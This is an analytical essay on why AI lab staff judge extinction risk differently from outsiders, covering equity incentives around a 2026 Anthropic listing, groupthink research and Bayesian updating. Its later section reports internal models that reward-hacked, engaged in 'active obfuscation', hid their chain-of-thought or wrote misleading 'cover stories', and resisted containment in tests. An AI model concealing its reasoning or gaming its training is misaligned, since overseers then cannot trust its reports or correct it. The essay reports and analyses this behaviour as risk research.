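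Anthropic's pay arrangements are the best known because it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most of its RSUs vest over four years and also required the company to list. So until the listing, employees with RSUs had a financial reason to dislike anything that might delay it. The options held by Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, show how strong the incentive to stay can be. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that he received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 each, a quarter of which vested after a year and the rest monthly over the next three. At the end of 2025, about 8.2 million of them were not yet exercisable. If he had resigned then, he would have given up options worth roughly $670 million at the listing price of $83.

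Few employees hold nearly that much, but the typical amounts are large. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates from Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, that up to 2,800 of them hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites a lower estimate from Sacra, a research firm, that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million. Sacra counted only vested equity, at a lower valuation, and both firms relied on models because the prospectus doesn't give individual holdings. The prospectus does give totals for options, which carried $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September, $73 billion of it vested. The unvested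 $46 billion comes to almost $9 million per employee, though the actual amounts vary widely.

Staff could sell some of their equity before the listing. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, Anthropic offered in 2025 to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million per person. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. At the listing it was valued at about $1.5 trillion, so employees who had sold the least did best.

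The listing lets them sell more, but in stages. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes the terms for ordinary staff, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* those for the seven co-founders:

| Who | When they may sell | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Day of listing, 19 November 2026 | 10% of holdings |
| Staff | After the first results as a listed company, early in 2027 | A further 35% |
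| Staff | Later | The rest, through plans fixed in advance |
| Co-founders | After first-quarter 2027 results, or 180 days after the prospectus if sooner | Up to 29% |
| Co-founders | After third-quarter 2027 results, or 365 days after the prospectus if sooner | The rest |

Under a prearranged trading plan, an employee commits in writing to the number of shares she will sell, the price and the date, and many staff must then wait 60 days before the first sale. The rule makes insider trading harder and lets executives talk more openly with staff about sensitive matters. It also means that an employee who learns something alarming at work can't sell right away, so she stays exposed to the share price for at least two months while she decides what to make of the news.

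OpenAI had not gone public by late November. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which earns most of its money from advertising. If equity biases people, a DeepMind researcher should find it easier than an Anthropic researcher with the same risk estimate to say that frontier development ought to slow down. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups.

### What a $10 million holding gives someone a reason to believe

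Suppose an engineer has $10 million in her lab's shares and puts the risk of extinction at 5%. If extinction made the shares worthless, their expected value would be 0.95 × $10 million, or $9.5 million. If she came to think the risk was 10%, their expected value would fall to $9 million, a loss of $0.5 million on paper.

Even that figure is too high, because it assumes that the catastrophe would happen before she sold. Suppose she spreads the 10% evenly over the next 20 years and plans to sell everything within two. The chance of catastrophe in those two years is about 1%, compared with about 0.5% if her total estimate is 5%. Doubling the estimate then costs her around $50,000. She would also lose her house, her savings and everyone she knows in an extinction, so the shares add little to her reasons for hoping that it won't happen. Those other reasons can't explain a gap between insiders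 and outsiders, because outsiders have them too.

Now suppose she concludes, along with many colleagues and some governments, that AI development should slow down, and that the slowdown halves the share price. She loses $5 million, or $4.75 million if we allow for the 5% chance she gives extinction. In purely financial terms, that's as bad as raising her estimate from 5% to 52.5%.

The halving is an assumption, but a slowdown would threaten the share price. In late November Anthropic's shares traded at about 40 times its sales over the previous year. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, market analyst Fiona Cincotta says that a slower data-centre buildout could hold back Anthropic's development, its future revenue and therefore its valuation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that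 the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, investors are paying for the work that people worried about AI risk most want to slow.

So equity gives the engineer little reason to deny the danger but a strong reason to deny that it calls for slowing down. She can accept a 10% or even a 25% risk and keep all of her money if she also believes that a rival would go ahead anyway, that safety research needs the most advanced models, or that her own company is the most careful. Any of these could be true, but outsiders should look for the influence of pay in these beliefs. A survey that measures only p(doom) won't detect that influence.

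One objection is that a single engineer's opinion hardly affects whether the industry slows down. If a slowdown would cost her $5 million and her change of mind raised its chance by one in ten thousand, her expected loss would be $500, which is too little to motivate self-deception. Similarly, a billionaire who votes for higher taxes on billionaires loses almost nothing in expectation, since his vote is very unlikely to decide the outcome.

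I think this objection misjudges how motivated reasoning works. People can want a result they have no power to influence. Kunda's caffeine drinkers could not make coffee safer by doubting the article. Similarly, an employee who holds shares hopes that the price will go up, and that hope may be enough to make her judge arguments for a pause harshly. She does control whether she resigns, and she may feel that she has to if she decides that the work is wrong. If $4 million of her $10 million hasn't vested, resigning costs her $4 million, whatever the rest of the industry does. The belief she has most reason to avoid is therefore that her own work is wrong.

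An industry-wide slowdown would hurt an employee with equity less than a slowdown by her company alone, because no rival would take its customers. It might raise profits for a while, if the labs spent less on training new models and went on selling the existing ones. Dario Amodei publicly called for the industry to pace its development in September, two months before Anthropic's listing. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic won't do so on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Its leaders might take this position to protect the share price, or because they sincerely believe that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody worse.

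Money could also push estimates of risk upwards. Shares in a lab are worth more if AI turns out to be immensely powerful, and only immensely powerful AI is likely to kill everyone. Suppose that, without shares, an engineer would put the chance of such AI at 50% and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 20%, which makes the overall risk 10%. If owning shares leads her to raise the first number to 80% and cut the second to 12%, the two biases almost cancel out, and her estimate of the overall risk is 9.6%.

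### Optimism at Google and on Wall Street

Google's internal prediction markets come closer than experiments with students to showing how years of holding shares affect a company's staff. From 2005, Google staff could bet play money, which could win them prizes, on questions such as whether a project would finish on time or how many people would use a product. Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz analysed about two and a half years of trading by almost 1,500 employees in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2009). On average, staff paid too much for bets on outcomes that would be good for Google, and their optimism was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising.

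The link between Google's share price and its employees' optimism makes this study relevant, because a good day on the stock market usually has little bearing on whether a team will meet its deadline. But the link doesn't show that wealth causes the optimism. Good news about the company could raise the share price and also justify some optimism about its projects, and a rising price may cheer up people who own few shares. Newly hired staff also bet optimistically, which suggests that Google attracted enthusiasts, or that people are happiest in a new job, at least as much as it suggests that equity gradually corrupts judgment.

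*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company. The markets' forecasts had mean squared errors as much as 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts. Their most notable flaw was optimism at Google, but the flaws generally shrank over time, partly because more experienced traders bet against them. Those traders learned from seeing which of their bets won. Nobody gets that kind of correction on the probability of human extinction, so a bias that faded at Google could persist indefinitely at an AI lab.

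Anthropic's staff now also have a public share price to follow. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the stock closed its first day at $97.17, and *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that it was down to $81.91 by 24 November. The engineer whose shares were worth $10 million at the listing price would have seen them rise to $11.7 million and then fall to $9.9 million within a week. That $1.8 million drop is more than three times her paper loss from doubling her estimate of extinction. If moods at Anthropic follow the price as they did at Google, she might give a more hopeful answer on the first day of trading than on 24 November.

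*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, examines whether the people who packaged mortgages into bonds before the 2008 crash knew that house prices were about to collapse. It compares the home purchases and sales of 400 managers in the mortgage-bond business with those of 400 lawyers and 400 stock analysts whose work had nothing to do with housing. Managers who expected a crash had good reason to sell their homes, or at least to put off buying bigger ones. On average, the managers did neither in 2004–2006, and some groups of them were particularly aggressive in buying more property.

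Most of the mortgage managers were not knowingly selling dangerous products, since they made the same mistake with their own money. Cheng, Raina and Xiong took this as a reason to give beliefs a larger part, alongside bad incentives, in explaining the crisis. But the study doesn't show where the beliefs came from. Bonuses may have made the managers optimistic, optimists may have chosen the business, or colleagues may have repeated the same assumptions to one another. The result is discouraging for an outsider trying to judge AI risk, because working closest to the mortgages gave the average manager no visible advantage over a lawyer in judging the housing market.

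The same method would be harder to use on lab staff. The two Amodeis each sold more than $280 million of shares to the underwriters the day after the listing, according to the Straits Times. This is weak evidence that they lack confidence in the company, since each sold less than 1.5% of a holding worth over $20 billion. Someone who expects a crash, a government-imposed slowdown or the end of the world would sell, but so would anyone whose financial adviser told her not to keep all her savings in one company. Employees who could sell 45% of their shares by early 2027 but choose to keep them all would be more revealing, because they presumably don't expect a slowdown.

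### Critics' salaries, staff pledges and people who pay to speak

Insiders often reply that their critics have financial incentives too. Charities that warn of extinction raise money from donors who fear it, and a director who announced that the danger was negligible would probably lose most of those donors. This is a fair point, and bias that raises critics' estimates of the risk could explain part of the gap between their estimates and insiders'.

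However, the two incentives differ in size and often in direction. A machine-learning researcher who earns $200,000 at a safety charity could probably earn more at a lab if she decided that the risk was small. A lab engineer who decides that the risk is intolerable and quits gives up millions. The reply is strongest when it concerns people who have built their reputation and skills on making the case for danger, since they would find it hard to earn as much doing anything else. It is weak against university researchers in other fields, or forecasters who would earn the same whatever they predicted. Accusing either side of motivated reasoning also only explains why someone might hold a view if it were false, without showing that it is false. The accusation can therefore help in weighing people's testimony, but it doesn't answer their arguments.

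Some insiders have a better reply, that they intend to give the money away. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, or about $112 billion at the listing price. About half of the staff take part in the company's donation programme, and Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares, roughly a tenth of what staff hold. A smaller group made promises before they were rich. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* cites a count of more than 60 current and former employees who have promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, an organisation for people making such pledges. Dario Amodei joined it as a student in 2010, and Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) also lists Hubinger as a member, one of the lab employees who give high estimates of the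 risk.

Pledges are some evidence of character, since a person who promised a tenth of their income as a student was not thinking about a stock listing. They do less to remove the financial incentive, because someone who gives away 10% keeps 90%. The founders would keep about $4 billion each, and the prospectus calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Pledging can even increase the donor's stake in the share price, because Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a long-serving employee pledges. If the engineer with $10 million pledges $1 million, her chosen charities will receive $4 million and she will keep $9 million. If the share price then halves, she and the charities lose $6.5 million between them, compared with $5 million if she had pledged nothing. She also has an unselfish reason to want the company to grow, which is probably easier to accept without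 question than a selfish one.

A stronger commitment would be to give away everything the lab pays her above what she could earn elsewhere, and to tell her friends so they can hold her to it. She would then lose nothing personally by changing her mind, provided she didn't care which charities received the money. Her confidence that she is indifferent to money is much weaker evidence that pay isn't affecting her judgment.

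The last reply is that some staff do speak out at a cost, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic before his equity had vested. Their choices show that money doesn't decide what everyone thinks. It is harder to draw conclusions about the thousands who stayed. They may have looked at the same facts and honestly judged the work worthwhile, or some might have left if it had cost them less.

The next year should provide some evidence on this, because leaving is about to cost staff less money. Employees who leave keep their vested shares, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* notes that many staff can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. If resignations rise sharply after that, the reason may simply be that more staff can afford to retire. But if the people who resign then start saying that the company should slow down, after not saying so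 while their shares were vesting, the money probably affected what they thought or what they were willing to say.

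## Colleagues and culture: whether labs shape what their staff believe

Even without equity, working at a lab could change what staff think about AI risk, because they spend their working days, and often their evenings, with one another. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi described an AI community where many people live together, read the same books, go to the same parties and use the same jargon. Her guest, Jasmine Sun, who writes about that community in San Francisco, agreed that its insularity is a big part of what divides it from the public. For example, Sun said that many AI researchers she knows look forward to a universal basic income and a life of leisure, while most Americans dislike the idea because they want to work. But people who already want a life of leisure may be more likely to move to San Francisco, so the difference could come from selection.

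### Evidence, approval and arguments

A new employee may treat her colleagues' opinions as evidence, which is reasonable, since capable people who worry about the models they work on probably have some reason to. But she would be wrong to count the same reason several times. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each worried colleague. After five colleagues she reaches 29%. If all five are worried because they read the same memo, she should have multiplied only once, which gives 7%. Five calm colleagues who share one reason could mislead her just as badly. If she divided the odds by 1.5 for each of them, she would go from 5% to 0.7%, when dividing once would give 3.4%.

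She may also want their approval. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students heard a roomful of people give a plainly wrong answer about the lengths of some lines. They went along with it about a third of the time, and much less often when they could write their answers privately. Sounding worried about AI might win the engineer approval at a lab but lose it at a start-up. Sun says that "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in disaster, has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, but Sun is mainly describing investors and start-ups. This is less true at the labs, where many doomers work and technical safety research earns respect.

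An employee who never counts an argument twice and doesn't care what her colleagues think of her can still misjudge the risk if she hears only some of the arguments. If there are five good reasons to worry and five equally good reasons not to, and her colleagues mention four of one and one of the other, she can weigh everything she hears fairly and still end up with a lopsided view. Asking another colleague won't correct it, because he has heard the same five arguments.

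Lab staff can therefore become better informed than outsiders by learning from their colleagues' opinions. Seeking approval and hearing only some of the arguments mostly make their views more alike.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word "groupthink" in the early 1970s with a theory of how intelligent advisers could agree on terrible decisions. According to Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), he built the theory by comparing four American disasters (the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the 1950 advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam) with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that groupthink arises in close-knit groups that have little contact with outsiders, a leader who pushes his own preference and no methodical way of weighing options. Members come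 to think the group is invulnerable and morally right, pressure dissenters, censor their own doubts and overestimate how far everyone agrees.

The evidence for groupthink is limited, although the theory is well known and seems to fit frontier labs, which are secretive, under pressure from rivals and often convinced of their good intentions. Aldag and Fuller argued in the 1990s that people had generalised widely from a small and restricted sample of cases. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence "at best, mixed". Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that after almost 40 years researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

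The weakest part of the theory is the idea that cohesiveness causes groupthink. Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared accounts of ten historical decisions, and Esser reports that they agreed with Janis about which of his cases were groupthink. Poor organisation and procedure seemed to make groups too eager to agree, but cohesiveness did not. In a 1984 laboratory test, *Groupthink*, groups of intermediate cohesiveness made the best decisions, and very cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended to make the worst. The researchers found this only after redefining their categories of cohesiveness, so it deserves little weight.

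Friendship among a lab's staff is therefore a poor warning sign. Better indicators are whether the chief executive announces a preferred answer before discussion and whether the lab has a fixed procedure for considering alternatives. The jury in the trial of the car maker John DeLorean met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of its symptoms. Two researchers who studied the case credited the jury's methodical way of working.

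In another reanalysis, Clark McCauley judged that advisers in two of six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, had gone along in public without being convinced, while advisers in the other four had come to believe what the group believed. An anonymous survey of lab staff would uncover private doubts like those in the first two cases, but staff who had come to share the group's view would have no such doubts to report.

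### When other people's denial makes the truth worse

The economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, showed how a whole organisation could ignore a warning even if its members learned nothing from one another's opinions and had no wish to fit in. In his model everybody receives the same news at the same time:

1. The members of a group work on a joint project. Each decides whether to put in effort ($e=1$), at a cost of $c$, or to stop ($e=0$). Member $i$ eventually receives $\theta\,[\alpha e_i+(1-\alpha)\bar e_{-i}]$, where $\bar e_{-i}$ is the average effort of the others and $1-\alpha$ measures how far her fortunes depend on them.
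2. The value of the project, $\theta$, is $\theta_H$ if the news is good, which has probability $q$, and $\theta_L$ if it is bad.
3. Someone who receives bad news can face it and stop working, or deny it (by ignoring it, explaining it away or forgetting it) and carry on.
4. Until the project ends, each person enjoys or dreads the result she expects. The weight of these feelings is $s$. Denial gives her hope in the meantime, but she pays for it by working on a bad project.

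Suppose a team of ten has $\alpha=0.1$, $q=0.9$, $c=0.5$ and $s=0.12$. A good project is worth 10 to each member and a bad one −10. The table shows one engineer's choice when the news is bad, ignoring the discounting of later payoffs.

| | The other nine face the news | The other nine deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Result she expects if she faces it | 0 | −9 |
| Result she expects if she denies it | +10 | +8 |
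| Comfort she gains by denying it (difference × 0.12) | 1.2 | 2.04 |
| What denial costs her (0.5 in effort, 1 in extra losses) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Her choice | Face it | Deny it |

The engineer and the news are the same in both columns. If her colleagues face the news, they stop, and the truth is merely disappointing. If they deny it, the truth is that nine people are making her future worse, and she would have to live with knowing that. (She expects only +8 in that case because she knows that people in this team, herself included, forget bad news. Remembering none tells her nothing, so she falls back on the original odds of 90 to 10.)

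Either pattern keeps itself going once it is established. If all ten face the news, nobody loses anything, and if all ten deny it, each loses 10 plus the effort. Bénabou proves that both patterns are possible, for some values of $s$, when

$$(1-q)(\theta_H-\theta_L)<(1-\alpha)(-\theta_L)$$

The right-hand side is the harm that her colleagues' denial does to her, and it has to be large. In the example, the two sides are 2 and 9. If carrying on with a bad project still benefits everyone else, as optimism does in a losing sports team, the effect reverses and her colleagues' denial makes it easier for her to face the facts.

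Bénabou draws several further conclusions. Denial is more likely when people have more at stake in the group's success and fewer ways to leave. Subordinates tend to adopt their managers' attitude to bad news, because a manager's delusions can put them out of work, while their own do the manager little harm. When members' fates depend closely on one another, worse news can push a group that used to be realistic into denial. And people who are already committed will refuse to listen to a dissenter, even though they would all have been better off agreeing beforehand to protect dissent.

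Lab staff meet many of these conditions. They work on a new technology with a huge upside and a small chance of disaster, and unvested shares and specialised skills make it hard to leave. But the model doesn't easily explain why insiders would deny the risk of extinction more than outsiders do. Extinction would kill outsiders too, and they can't stop the labs either. They also have no project to abandon, so they lose nothing by denying the risk. The model therefore predicts at least as much denial outside the labs. It applies better to bad news that would hurt mainly the lab, such as evidence that its main safety method doesn't work or that a release should wait. If Bénabou is right, staff are most likely to deceive themselves together about news of this kind.

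It is also unclear whether lab employees take their beliefs from their leaders. The heads of the leading labs have said publicly that AI could cause extinction, yet leogao, the OpenAI researcher, says it is really hard for leaders to make employees believe or care about particular things. Sun thinks employees also influence leaders, because executives who care little about safety may talk about it to attract researchers who do. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had formally studied this kind of shared self-deception inside a firm. He relied on case studies and on the mortgage managers' house purchases, which also fit several other explanations.

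### Pressures on safety researchers

leogao thinks labs severely distort the judgment of the people who do safety research there, and lists several pressures on them:

- to work on making models more capable, or on safety methods that also do this or can go into a product;
- to avoid thinking too hard about how an approach might eventually fail, if it already works;
- to believe that it is good for the company to go faster and win;
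- to trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments;
- to justify their work by tiny improvements to big projects, instead of trying anything ambitious;
- to overestimate what people know inside labs and dismiss work done outside them.

The second and fourth pressures reinforce each other. Suppose a team trains a model to be honest by having people check its answers. This may work well as long as the checkers can tell true answers from false ones. Today's results can't settle whether it would work on a model whose answers nobody can check, so the case for worry rests entirely on abstract argument. A researcher who has learned to discount such arguments will see the method succeed every month and lower her estimate of the risk, without having learned anything about the models that worried her in the first place.

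leogao's evidence is that the median person at a lab often underpredicts both how fast AI will improve and how badly models will misbehave. Many outsiders have also underestimated AI progress, so that error doesn't reveal much about labs. Underpredicting misbehaviour would be more telling, because it is what we would expect from the pressures on the list, but nobody has published a comparison of insiders' and outsiders' forecasts of it. leogao also thinks that the online communities most worried about AI have distortions of their own, in roughly the opposite direction, and recommends spending time in both places. I find this advice sensible, though it doesn't imply that the truth lies halfway between them, and leogao thinks it lies much closer to the worried side.

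### Why researchers who see the danger keep building

Sun's interviews are the best account of what lab researchers say in private. She spoke with researchers from frontier labs, some of them friends and some strangers, for an hour each and off the record. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all had no idea, and many said it was a scary time. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace a great many jobs within a few years. She told 80,000 Hours that it is not uncommon for lab researchers to put the chance of AI killing everybody at around 10%.

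When she asked why they were building it anyway, the more common answer was that ending disease, making goods much cheaper and freeing people from demeaning work would be worth the risk. She was more disturbed by a widespread sense that somebody will build superintelligence whatever any one person does. People who believe this can easily conclude that they might as well take part, make the technology somewhat safer and secure a financial stake in the future.

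Sun gives no counts, and people who agree to talk to a writer about this subject for an hour have probably thought about it more than their colleagues have. Still, neither of these answers denies the danger, so staff who repeat them to one another could become more comfortable with their jobs without lowering their estimates of the risk.

The answers may not come from the labs. Sun found a similar fatalism about technology in the wider industry and while travelling in China. People also adapt to labs before they join. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said about half her cohort had decided to graduate early for lab jobs and had chosen dissertation topics to help them get hired. Some of what looks like selection when people join may therefore be influence that began two years earlier.

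### "If we stop, someone less careful will lead"

Sun heard this argument as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." The argument is sometimes right, so it deserves a careful answer.

Suppose lab A is deciding whether to drop out of a race with lab B. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the chance of catastrophe if A or B is the first to build superintelligence, and $k$ the chance that A gets there first if it stays in. A's presence also makes the race faster and leaves everyone less time for testing, which adds a risk of $x$. If A drops out, the risk is $p_B$. If A stays, it is $p_B-k(p_B-p_A)+x$. Staying is better only if

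$$k\,(p_B-p_A)>x$$

If the risk is 10% if A wins and 15% if B wins, and A has a one-in-three chance of winning, A's extra care lowers the overall risk by 1.7 percentage points. A should stay in the race if its presence adds one point of risk, but leave if it adds three. So the argument is sound when B would carry on alone, A is more careful, and A does little to speed up the race. Even then, it doesn't count against both labs slowing down together. If a joint slowdown would cut the risk to 5%, anyone who works at A for this reason should strongly support one, as Carlsmith does.

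The staff of rival labs can't all be right when they make this argument about each other. If the staff of five equal-sized labs all believe their own lab is the most careful, at least 80% of them are mistaken, because at most one lab can be. Weaker claims can be true at several labs at once, since staff at every lab except the least careful can truthfully say that some other lab is less careful. But that matters only if the less careful lab would take the lead. People may also mean different things by "careful". One lab might be better at preventing terrorists from misusing its models and another at keeping its models under human control, so staff at both could be right about the danger they have in mind.

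If each lab teaches the argument to its recruits, an engineer with offers from A and B will learn that whichever lab she turned down is reckless. She will probably hear about every lapse at that lab and hear excuses for lapses at her own. If her belief about which lab is safer depends on which offer she accepted, an outsider can learn almost nothing about the labs from it. She could test the belief by asking what she would think had she taken the other job, but Babcock's students remained biased after learning about the bias, which suggests that this takes more than a moment's reflection.

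The argument also makes a person's behaviour depend little on how high she thinks the risk is. If an alarming result doubles her estimates, to 20% for A and 30% for B, the benefit of A's staying in the race doubles too, from 1.7 points to 3.3. Unless she raises her estimate of how much A's presence adds to the danger, she will conclude that the work is even more important. A recruit who has absorbed the argument can therefore become much more frightened without becoming more inclined to stop, and outsiders will see her rising estimate as proof of an open mind.

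### Labs where people talk about extinction and labs where they don't

If all the employees of a lab gave equal weight to one another's opinions, their estimates would converge but the average would stay the same. Colleagues change the average only when some people's opinions count for more. In the earlier example of a growing lab, 100 founders put the risk at 30%, and the recruits, who outnumber them seven to one after three years, arrive at 5%. Without any influence, the average is 8%. It rises to 15% if the recruits move a third of the way towards the founders' view, and falls to 7% if the founders move a third of the way towards the recruits' view. In a company founded by worried people, conformity to the founders' view counteracts the effect of hiring less worried recruits, and it could leave insiders' estimates well above those of a public that rarely thinks about the subject.

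This might describe Anthropic better than OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, whereas leogao describes OpenAI as a company that has grown too fast to keep one culture. But leogao also says that Anthropic is especially prone to believing that its own success is good for the world. If both descriptions are accurate, Anthropic's culture might raise its employees' estimates of the risk and also make them more confident that their company should keep going. However, leogao works for a competitor and knows Anthropic from the outside, and Carlsmith's impression that the median person there was much less worried than he was suggests that not everyone there is alarmed. Tracking the estimates of people who joined the two labs with similar views would settle the matter, but nobody has published such a comparison.

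Colleagues have also had little time to influence most of Anthropic's staff. The company's headcount grew almost fivefold between 2025 and September 2026, so nearly four in five employees, or more, had joined recently. If a recruit puts the risk at 5% and moves a tenth of the way each year towards colleagues who put it at 20%, she will be at 6.5% after one year. With so many new staff, culture can explain a large gap only if people change their minds within months of joining.

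leogao's claim that most staff have no strong view about extinction raises another doubt. leogao compares them to Amazon employees, few of whom have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. A lab doesn't need a taboo to keep colleagues from settling their deepest disagreements, because they have families, houses and pleasant workmates to think about. The obvious objection is that delivery drones won't kill everyone, and that people must surely think about something that might. But plenty of people live near volcanoes without having an estimate of when the next eruption will come.

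If leogao is right, most lab employees rarely talk about extinction, so their colleagues have little chance to change their minds about it. But people without a settled view are also the easiest to persuade. Two engineers who join with no opinion could hold very different views a year later if one sits with a safety team that discusses extinction over lunch and the other sits with a group from Google that discusses server costs.

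## Access: whether staff judge differently because they see unreleased models

Lab staff may also judge the risk differently because they know things that outsiders don't. If this were the whole explanation, an outsider who saw the same results would come to agree with them. This explanation flatters insiders the most, and some events in 2026 make it possible to check parts of it.

### What staff see first

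Staff use new models before customers do, and some models never reach customers. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff also have far more computing power to run the models. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours. A customer using a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million in the same time. Someone who has only asked a model quick questions can sincerely doubt that it has abilities a lab researcher has seen it use.

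Staff also see training go wrong. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for passing tests, and a capable model may find that cheating gets more reward. If a lab corrects or abandons such a version before release, customers never use it. In a risk document on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that previous versions had, in rare cases, engaged in "active obfuscation". The company didn't think this made seriously harmful actions much more likely.

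Staff may also be the first to learn that a safety method has stopped working, or of an incident the company hasn't yet announced. Outsiders can go on trusting a technique for months because the last paper about it reported success. But staff also learn early when a safeguard holds up or a new model performs worse than expected. Better access could therefore make insiders' estimates of risk either higher or lower than outsiders'.

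### How far ahead the internal models were

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on 14 August, in a risk report covering February to July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model line. Staff were already using it heavily for coding and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. In the same report, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk of AI acting against its makers' intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

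Model 2's lead was probably modest. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview earlier in the year. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects this gap understates the difference.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes such a lead from inside the company. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives internal figures for log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year when one that scored about 0.76 began to solve them. Pachocki wrote that it felt "deeply surreal" for the former mathematicians on the staff to watch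 answers to questions they had long thought about arrive one after another in a single chat thread. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, and expects the main methods of checking whether a model is aligned to decline further.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Researchers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story". Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies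 to stop training new models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. In Mills's account, neither company disputed what the sources said about the models.

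Two dozen sources can't show how common a view is. Even 30 sources who all worked at Anthropic would be under 0.6% of its staff, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The specific claims about hidden reasoning depend less on the number of sources, since one person who ran the test could be right about it. They also fit what the labs have published. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the industry, thought in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* that some of the alarm might be public relations and some seemed genuine.

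Some of the alarm doesn't require inside knowledge. One researcher told Mills that models actually smarter than people will be able to trick them, which would defeat many current safety schemes. Outsiders have made the same argument for years without seeing an unreleased model. Insiders with similar access also disagree about whether to stop training, so access can't be the only thing that shapes their views.

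### How far one result should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence justifies. Write $H$ for the hypothesis that AI will cause a catastrophe and $E$ for the evidence. In its odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

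Suppose an engineer puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Her team is about to test whether a new model conceals its reasoning. She thinks the test has a 60% chance of finding concealment if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it isn't. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise her odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A negative result has a ratio of 0.4/0.8, or one half, and would lower them to 1 to 18, or 5.3%.

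| Result | How likely she thinks it is | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model conceals its reasoning | 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24% | 25% |
| It doesn't | 76% | 5.3% |

The average of her two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, is 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3%, or 10%. That is the estimate she started with. The same holds for any test, because

$$\sum_E P(E)\,P(H\mid E)=\sum_E P(H\text{ and }E)=P(H)$$

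So she can't expect private evidence to raise her estimate on average. If she did, she would already have a reason to raise it. She can expect to change her mind, and can think a large rise is possible, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probability, have to balance.

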